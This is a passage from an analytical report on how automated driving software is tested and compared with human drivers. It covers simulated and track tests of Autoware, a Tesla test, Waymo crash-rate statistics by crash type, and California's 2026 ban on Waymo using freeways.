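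The cut-ins also turned out easier than planned. High-risk cases are meant to require braking of more than 4.41 m/s², but by the researchers' own calculation, only one run required that much and only one other required more than 2 m/s². In 98 of the 108 runs, the tested vehicle was braking from the moment the other car began to move over. The risk levels are based on its normal speed of 8.3 metres per second (30 km/h), so a car that had already slowed down may have faced a milder cut-in. The calculation is also rough. In the run calculated to need 4.88 m/s², the car averaged about 2 m/s² and still avoided a collision.

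The same problem appears in *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025), which recreated a recorded cut-in for Apollo, another open-source driving system. When the other car began to move over, the gap was 7 metres in the recording but about 36 metres in the simulation. The paper attributes the difference to Apollo detecting the other car and slowing down. Slowing early may be good driving, but it meant that Apollo was not tested on the planned cut-in.

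The roundabout results support running each case three times. Three of the four failed cases produced a collision in only one or two of their runs, so a single run could have missed the collision. The results also cast some doubt on the assumption behind the confidence level, because if the same case can end either way, a pass is weaker evidence that similar cases would pass.

When other vehicles entered the roundabout in front of the tested vehicle, the software usually reacted in time but hardly slowed the vehicle down. In 96 of the 102 collisions, it braked at an average of 0.5 m/s² or less. In the other six, the tested vehicle went first, then braked almost to a standstill just past the point where the two paths met, and the other car hit it from behind.

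### One crash every 332 miles

The second test runs the software in continuous traffic in a simulated copy of Mcity. In each episode, the car drives a route with a main road, traffic lights and roundabouts until it completes one lap or crashes. Background drivers make dangerous mistakes far more often than real drivers do, and importance sampling corrects the crash rate for this.

Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 episodes in 936 hours. After weighting, the software had 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles. They compare this with 3.00 crashes per *million* miles for drivers in Michigan, so the software's rate was about 1,000 times as high.

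The true ratio is probably lower, because the simulator records every contact while the Michigan figure presumably covers only crashes reported to the police. If people have 1.6 unreported crashes for every reported one, as Wang and Knipling estimated for lane-change crashes, the ratio falls to about 390. If the Michigan figure is total crashes divided by total miles, it also counts a two-car crash once even though two drivers were in it. Adjusting for that could halve the ratio again, to about 200, but the software would still be far more dangerous than a human driver.

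The rate covers every kind of crash on the route, not just those during merges or lane changes. But one weakness that Liu and colleagues describe matches the scenario test. When Autoware was already in a roundabout with the right of way and another driver pushed in, it didn't respond until the other car was in its path, which caused several crashes.

### Laps that ended with a stuck car

The crash rate excludes episodes in which the simulation or the driving software behaved abnormally, for example when the car got stuck on the route. The paper doesn't give the number of excluded episodes.

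There are reasons to exclude some of these episodes, since a simulator fault isn't evidence about the driving software and a car that sits still for an hour adds no miles. But at least one cause was a real flaw in Autoware. At a small roundabout, if another car edged slightly into the Autoware car's path while entering, the software planned a new route around it, but the Autoware car then stayed where it was. Liu and colleagues reported the problem to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. Excluding such episodes removes some of the encounters in which the software handled another vehicle's merge badly.

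Excluding the episodes in which the car got stuck could bias the crash rate either way. A stuck car might have been hit from behind if the episode had continued, which would have raised the rate. But if the miles it drove before getting stuck were also left out, the published rate is too high.

Leaving out stuck laps may barely change the crash rate, even when many laps fail. If 900 of 1,000 one-mile laps finish, 3 end in a crash and 97 end with the car stuck halfway round, the rate is about 3.3 crashes per thousand miles without the stuck laps and about 3.2 with them. But the share of laps that fail is 0.3% without the stuck laps and 10% with them. Reporting stuck laps separately, as some merging studies do with timeouts, would show both kinds of failure.

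### Simulated drivers tuned to Michigan's crashes

Liu and colleagues had tuned the simulated drivers to Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021, which is why those drivers' rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles is so close to the state's 3.00. But the statewide rate may be the wrong target for this route, because Autoware's test represents town driving in daylight and dry weather with a speed limit of 30 mph. The crash rate under those conditions could be higher or lower than in Michigan as a whole.

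The simulation's lane-changing rule, LC2013, kept the default settings of the SUMO simulator, while the rules for following other cars used settings fitted to recorded driving. The simulated drivers could therefore crash at the right overall rate and still cut in too often, too seldom or with unrealistic gaps. Such errors make the exact figure of 3.01 doubtful, though they are unlikely to explain a several-hundredfold difference.

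### Virtual traffic on a real track

Liu and colleagues then installed Autoware in a Lincoln MKZ and drove it on the real Mcity track, along the same route as in the simulation. All the other cars were virtual. An augmented-reality system sent their positions to the MKZ and the MKZ's position to the simulation, so the virtual drivers could react to it. This made it safe to stage crashes with a full-size vehicle.

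The track test used a real car's brakes, steering and tyres, but did not test its ability to detect other cars. As in the simulation, Autoware received the exact positions of the virtual cars instead of detecting them with its cameras and laser sensors. The test system can blend virtual cars into the camera images, which would have tested detection, but Liu and colleagues chose the simpler method.

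The paper reports "a variety of crash events, consistent with the simulation testing results" on the track. In the one crash it describes in detail, a virtual car ran a red light, and the Lincoln braked but hit it. The paper doesn't give a crash rate for the track or the number of laps, miles or crashes. Similar crashes were to be expected, because the same planning software faced the same kind of virtual drivers in simulation and on the track. The agreement suggests that real brakes and steering didn't change the kinds of crashes. It doesn't show that the software would crash once every 332 miles on a road, where it would have to detect other cars and deal with human drivers.

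The researchers could have measured a crash rate on the track. A car that crashes every 332 miles in ordinary traffic would need to drive about 10,000 miles to crash 30 times, but staging dangerous moments would greatly shorten the test, as it did in the same research group's 2023 track tests.

### Ten passes for a Tesla

Liu and colleagues also tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Unlike the Lincoln, the Tesla had to detect real objects with its own sensors. The objects were a dummy car and a dummy child, mounted on robotic platforms low enough for the Tesla to drive over. In five tests the dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path, and in five others the dummy child moved into the road away from a crossing. The Tesla was driving at about 20 mph and passed all ten tests.

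None of the cases involved a cut-in, a merge or a lane change. Ten passes are weak evidence even for the situations tested. If the cases were a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

In the May 2025 simulation, Autoware failed 21 of 57 cases with a left-turning car and 26 of 33 with a pedestrian away from a crossing. These results are not a fair basis for ranking Autoware against the Tesla, because the two faced different cases and only the Tesla had to detect anything. Liu and colleagues report no simulated runs of the Tesla, so its results can't be used to check the simulator's accuracy.

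The ten passes may not be typical of commercial systems. An opinion piece in The Hill reports that Mcity has run its scenario test on a range of them and found several deficiencies.

### How well simulation and track results agree

A simulator can miss failures that happen in reality or produce failures that happen only in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the first error "false confidence" and the second "false alarms". The paper reviews 235 studies of the difference between how a system performs in simulation and on real roads. Only 61 of them reported more than one kind of measurement, such as sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle movement or safety. The paper also warns that tests in a simulator built from real recordings won't necessarily produce the same verdicts as physical tests.

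No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report crash rates for the same merge or lane change both in simulation and on a track. The nearest ones mostly compare how the vehicle moves:

- *Experimental correlation virtual physical testing regulatory ADAS features* (2026) compares driver-assistance tests in simulation and on a proving ground, using measures such as braking response time and the spacing between vehicles. It reports enough agreement to replace physical tests for selected features.
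- *Establishing a Scalable Virtual Framework for ADAS Validation* is closer to the subject, because its traffic-jam system has to handle cut-ins. It builds simulated scenarios from real drives and compares the two one by one, but it sets simulation against recorded driving, not against a track test.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compared sources of simulation error by driving a model car around indoor tracks, where it had to stay in its lane and avoid obstacles. They repeated the same scenarios in full simulation, with the physical car receiving simulated sensor data, with virtual objects added to real sensor data, and with everything real. Differences in what the sensors picked up changed the driving more than differences in how the car moved. If that also holds for full-size cars, the Autoware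 track test left out the more important source of error.

It is also difficult to match simulated traffic to the traffic on the track. For *Empirical Simulation Validation* (2023), researchers recorded the other vehicles' movements on a proving ground and replayed them in the simulator. Their scenarios included left turns and a parked vehicle blocking the lane, but no merges. Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues point out in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation* that proving-ground tests have uncertainties too, so some disagreement between simulator and track results would remain even with a perfect simulator.

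A good comparison would also have to check whether the same cases failed in simulation and on the track. Suppose Autoware failed 14 of the same 46 cut-in cases in each. Both failure rates would be 30%, but if only four cases failed in both, the simulation would have predicted ten failures that didn't happen on the track and missed ten that did. Picking 14 cases at random would have predicted the track failures about as well.

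## Waymo's crashes on public roads and freeways

On public roads, automated cars must detect real vehicles driven by people, which Autoware did not have to do in the simulator or on the Mcity track. One company, Waymo, has driven far enough on public roads to produce meaningful crash rates. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs robotaxis in more than a dozen US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. The reduction for sideswipes and lane-change crashes was also 82%, measured per mile rather than per lane change.

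### Eleven crash types and a human benchmark

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) analyses the first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, and sorts crashes into eleven types. Five are collisions between vehicles: intersection, rear-end, lateral, head-on and backing. The others are crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, single-vehicle crashes, secondary crashes (which follow from an earlier collision), and everything else.

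The lateral type covers sideswipes and lane-change crashes. There is no separate type for merging, so a crash during a merge may count as lateral or rear-end.

To find out how many crashes human drivers would have had, Waymo's researchers go through four steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways.
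2. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.
3. They raise the number of injury crashes, because a federal estimate is that 32% of them never reach the police. Dividing by 0.68 adds about 47%.
4. They count crashed vehicles, not crashes.

The last step matters because a fleet operator counts each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022, the United States had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the first figure would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

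Kusano and colleagues found the largest reduction at intersections, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Their abstract lists six crash types with significantly fewer injury crashes, which do not include lateral or rear-end crashes. No type was significantly more common.

### Lateral and rear-end crashes through June 2026

Both reductions are statistically significant now that the data cover nearly five times as many miles. The table compares Waymo's crash counts with the numbers expected from human drivers over the same distance. The intervals account for chance variation in Waymo's counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

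| Crash type and outcome | Waymo | Expected from humans | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral, with an injury | 12 | 68 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 82% (69% to 91%) |
| Rear-end, with an injury | 88 | 169 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 48% (36% to 58%) |
| Lateral, with an airbag deployed | 3 | 23 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 87% (62% to 97%) |
| Rear-end, with an airbag deployed | 34 | 57 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 41% (17% to 59%) |

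Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The share is larger because Waymo's rates for other crash types are further below the human rates, not because its vehicles have rear-end crashes more often than human drivers do.

The correction for unreported injuries changes the result more for rear-end crashes than for lateral ones. Without it, the expected number of lateral injury crashes falls from 68 to about 46, and Waymo's 12 are still 74% below that. Expected rear-end injury crashes fall from 169 to about 115, which shrinks Waymo's reduction from 48% to 23%. A single national correction may not suit every crash type, since people may be less likely to report a stiff neck than a broken arm.

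The airbag figures are a useful check on the injury figures because they include no such correction and don't depend on how many people were in the car. A driverless car often travels empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The reductions in airbag crashes are close to those in injury crashes, so neither the correction nor the empty cars can explain most of Waymo's advantage.

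### Crashes that another driver caused

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It describes fault as a legal determination. A better reason is statistical. The human benchmark also includes drivers who did nothing wrong, so removing blameless crashes only from Waymo's data would make the comparison unfair.

For lane changes, this rule means that the 12 lateral crashes may include some in which another driver moved into the Waymo. The totals still limit how bad Waymo's own lane changes could be. In a typical sideswipe, one driver moves over and hits another, so the 68 expected involvements should include about 34 drivers who moved over. Even if the Waymo moved over in all 12 of its crashes, that would be 65% fewer than 34, though the true reduction could be as small as 38%, allowing for chance. This assumes the worst case, however, and Jang found that most driverless vehicles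 in same-direction sideswipes were standing still.

The comparison also covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police data omit vehicles that made no contact. This rule leaves out some crashes that a Waymo may have helped to cause. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a Waymo that slowed and edged left within its lane, preparing to pass a stopped truck. The driver of an SUV in the next lane was apparently startled, swerved and hit the opposite kerb. By Waymo's account, its car never left its lane or touched the SUV, so this crash wouldn't count. The rule applies equally to human drivers and Waymo, but it excludes one of the main ways a lane change can go wrong.

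### Which crashes get reported

American drivers generally have to report a crash to the police if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage. About half of all crashes still go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by car insurers.

Operators of automated vehicles follow a stricter rule. Since 2021, a federal order has required them to report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged or within 30 seconds after it disengages. Until June 2025, the order covered any physical contact, so even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park could count as a crash. The order now has damage thresholds closer to those for police reports, so totals from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. Both versions required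 operators to report crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag.

Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. The federal order doesn't require operators to report mileage, but Waymo publishes its total driverless mileage.

### IIHS's count: 68% fewer crashes

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, dealt with the mismatch by reading the crash reports. They started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't really crashes, didn't happen on a public road or happened while a person was driving, as well as two with no usable description, which left 736.

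Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, ignoring the cost of damaged sensors. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the rest. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both, for a total of 22% of the 736 crashes.

Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Over about 50 million miles, that is a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas.

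| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Waymo compared with humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower (55% to 88% lower) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |

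The two rear-end rows cover only two-vehicle crashes. Three of the nine sideswipes were between vehicles travelling in opposite directions, so at most six could have come from an ordinary lane change.

The question about a reasonable person greatly affects the result. The 736 crashes include 372 with a driverless Waymo. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% more than the human rate for police-reported crashes. Counting only the 25 that were a definite "yes" would give 0.5 per million miles, 88% fewer than the human rate. The first comparison is unfair because it compares every driverless Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to police. Teoh and colleagues made the cautious choice to include the "maybe" cases.

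The sideswipe count is especially sensitive to this choice. Across all companies, the 736 crashes included 134 same-direction sideswipes. Only 15 of these passed the test, 13 of them as a "maybe", so the count is 134, 15 or 2 depending on the rule.

Teoh and colleagues thought the automated vehicle might have been the main contributor in only one of the 15. This is encouraging about the vehicles' own lane changes, but the operators wrote the descriptions. To test how much this matters, Jang had a language model read similar reports. The recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one in 26 crashes, but the model reached the same conclusion from the operators' descriptions in only seven of them. People may read the descriptions more critically than the model, but they also can't recover details that the operator left out.

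### Does hesitant driving cause rear-end crashes?

Among the two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, while a Waymo hit the car in front only twice. Taken alone, that imbalance seems to support the old suspicion that automated cars make rear-end crashes more likely by hesitating and surprising the drivers behind them, as Apple's test car may have done while merging.

The rates suggest instead that the imbalance exists mainly because Waymo's cars so rarely hit anyone else. They were hit from behind less often per mile than human drivers' cars, or at worst about equally often. Hesitation could still cause some of the 13 crashes, and a car waiting at the end of an on-ramp may face a risk that an average over city streets doesn't show.

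### Why the two reductions differ

The 68% and 82% reductions differ mostly because they cover different types of crashes. Teoh and colleagues' 68% includes crashes that only damaged vehicles. For injury crashes alone, they found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%.

That agreement is partly luck, because the methods differ in several ways:

| | Waymo's safety data | Teoh and colleagues |
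|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, to December 2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any with an injury or a deployed airbag | Any that a reasonable person might report |
| Unreported human crashes | Adds an estimate for injury crashes | Adds nothing |
| Area for the human rate | Weighted towards the streets Waymo uses most | The whole urban area |

The last difference is largest in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest is presumably because the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, where Waymo's cars did not drive. In Phoenix, the two rates are 1.95 and 1.33, and the correction alone can explain the gap.

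Weighting by location makes sense, since a fleet that works in a crowded city centre shouldn't be compared with suburban drivers. But Waymo's 90% reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on that weighting. With the IIHS figures, the reduction in injury crashes there is 76%, based on only five Waymo crashes.

Both methods still find that Waymo's vehicles have far fewer crashes than human drivers, with reductions of 82% and 77% for lateral crashes or sideswipes. The human benchmark is an average that includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it's a lower standard than the competent and careful driver in the UN regulations.

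### No count of lane changes

Waymo lets anyone download its mileage by location, a list of its crashes, its comparisons with human drivers and a map of where its cars have driven. None of these files is described as containing the number of merges or lane changes. Without that number, readers can't tell whether a low lateral crash rate means that Waymo's cars change lanes safely or that they rarely change lanes.

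In the worst case described earlier, in which the Waymo moved over in all 12 lateral crashes, it would have had 35% as many crashes of this kind per mile as human drivers. Its risk per lane change would then equal theirs if it changed lanes 35% as often as they do. If it moved over in only six of the 12, the risks would be equal if it changed lanes about 18% as often.

A city robotaxi probably changes lanes more often than that, because it has to get around parked delivery vans, reach turning lanes and pull over for passengers. So Waymo's cars are probably safer than human drivers per lane change as well as per mile, but the published data can't confirm it.

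The rate per lane change is just as uncertain. If Waymo's cars changed lanes 0.36 times per mile, like the Virginia commuters, they made about 98 million lane changes and had one lateral injury crash per 8 million. If they changed lanes once every ten miles, the rate was one per 2.3 million. Neither rate is comparable with the earlier estimate of one reported crash per two million lane changes by human drivers, because most of the crashes in that estimate injured nobody.

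Government analysts have started to classify crashes by what the vehicles were doing beforehand. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) describes a review of 1,493 reported crashes. Its classification can separate crashes that happened during a lane change from those that happened while the vehicle was waiting at a light. Calculating a crash rate per lane change would also require the total number of lane changes, which the operators would have to supply.

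Ideally, Waymo would also publish how many lane changes its cars abandoned and how often the driver behind had to brake. Its cars constantly record the traffic around them, so the company could probably produce these figures without new equipment.

### Driverless service on freeways

None of these crash rates covers freeways, where merging is hardest to avoid and happens at the highest speeds. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways because driverless Waymos didn't use them during the study period. Freeways accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the cities studied.

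Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. A year later, it offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles so far for a statistical comparison, and it plans to publish one later.

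*From Stoplights to On-Ramps* provides human crash rates for that comparison, covering urban areas of Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. It reports freeways and surface streets separately and breaks the rates down by severity and crash type.

Some comparisons with human drivers wouldn't require a huge number of miles. Wang's national total works out at about 17 reported lane-change crashes per 100 million miles, or roughly 34 crashed vehicles. If that crashed-vehicle rate applied to freeways, a fleet that drove 9 million freeway miles without a lane-change crash could show, by the rule of three, that its rate was below the human average. A fleet with a few crashes would need to drive further, and showing a reduction in serious injuries would take far more miles.

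Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In one, an SUV entered a freeway, tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers complained of back pain.

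That crash began with another driver's decision to change lanes, but the Waymo's driving may have contributed if the driver wanted to get past it because it was unusually slow. If the Waymo was keeping pace with traffic, the crash provides little evidence about its software. A crash count does not distinguish between these two cases.

### California's freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The date comes from Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a second incident, on Highway 280, in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

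California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective actions, and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway driving in its other markets too. It had already halted freeway rides in California once that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

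Waymo points out that the incidents near the Highway 101 site involved no collisions or injuries, which is why the problem didn't show up in a crash rate. The three cars added miles but no crashes to Waymo's total, so if anything they lowered its crash rate.

The failure is closely related to merging, because when roadworks close a lane, every driver in it has to join the lane beside it before the closure begins. A car that continues past the cones has failed to merge, even if it hits nothing. Many simulated merge tests would count this as a failure because the car left the permitted road, but Waymo's public comparison has no equivalent category.

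The case for acting before crashes occur seems stronger here, though a regulator could reasonably wait for them before banning a fleet that has so few on city streets. Construction workers are behind those cones, often on foot and close to fast traffic, and a car that repeatedly enters their space has avoided killing someone partly by luck. The city record doesn't show whether waiting is safe here, because it covers different roads at lower speeds.

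The number of incursions per million freeway miles would be more informative than the ban. Three cars entering one closure might share a cause, such as an out-of-date map, and so count as one failure. Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and without their rate it's unclear whether Waymo's cars do so unusually often.

By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, and one of them still had no fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Like the ban, a recall concerns what a vehicle might do, so it can identify a danger before any crash, but it doesn't show how often the fault occurs.

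### Simulated and real crash rates for the same software

The most direct test of a simulator would be to use it to predict the crash rate of one version of the software and compare that prediction with the version's record on the road. Waymo has published results from both simulation and road driving, but they measure different things.

Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) extended this approach by comparing the software with a simulated human who is sober and watching the danger. The software reduced the risk of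 serious injury in every simulated event.

The 82% in Chandler matches Waymo's reduction in injury crashes on the road only by coincidence. The Chandler figure is the share of known fatal crashes that the software avoided after another driver had already made a dangerous mistake. The road figure compares injury crashes per mile, so it also includes the benefit of seldom getting into danger. A car could avoid 82% of the reconstructed crashes and still have a poor road record if it often created conflicts of its own.

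A proper comparison would take much more driving. At Waymo's current rate, a lateral injury crash happens about once every 23 million miles. Measuring that rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take about 96 crashes, or 2.2 billion miles, which is eight times as far as Waymo's driverless cars had travelled by June 2026. The company would replace its software many times over that distance, and its published record already combines all the versions it has used.

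A developer could compare its simulator with real driving much sooner by using events that are more frequent than crashes, such as other drivers braking behind a merging car or its own car abandoning a lane change. If the simulator predicted the rates of these events poorly, that would be a strong reason to doubt its crash rate, although accurate predictions wouldn't prove the crash rate right.

### When a driver supervises the lane change

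Crash figures are even harder to interpret when a driver supervises the system. General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, for example, require the driver to stay alert and take over when necessary. If the car starts to move into an occupied lane and the driver steers back, no crash is recorded, so the crash rate reflects the car and the driver together.

Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous lane changes in a million miles, and its drivers correct 98 of them while the other two end in crashes. If the drivers grow bored and correct only 90, the crash rate rises fivefold with no change in the software. IIHS warns that monotony reduces attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

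Crash counts for test vehicles with a safety driver have the same problem, because they omit crashes the driver prevented. Teoh and colleagues kept a crash in the automated group if the safety driver took over at the last moment and failed to avoid it. Among the crashes they judged possibly reportable, automated vehicles with a driver on board struck the other road user in 4 of 53 cases, compared with 11 of 64 for driverless Waymos. Interventions by safety drivers would lower the share, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

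Simulation can recover some of these missing crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators on board and includes simulations of what would probably have happened if the operators hadn't intervened. The Waymo ran into the vehicle ahead in only one crash. Another driver had cut in and braked immediately, and the collision happened only in the simulation.
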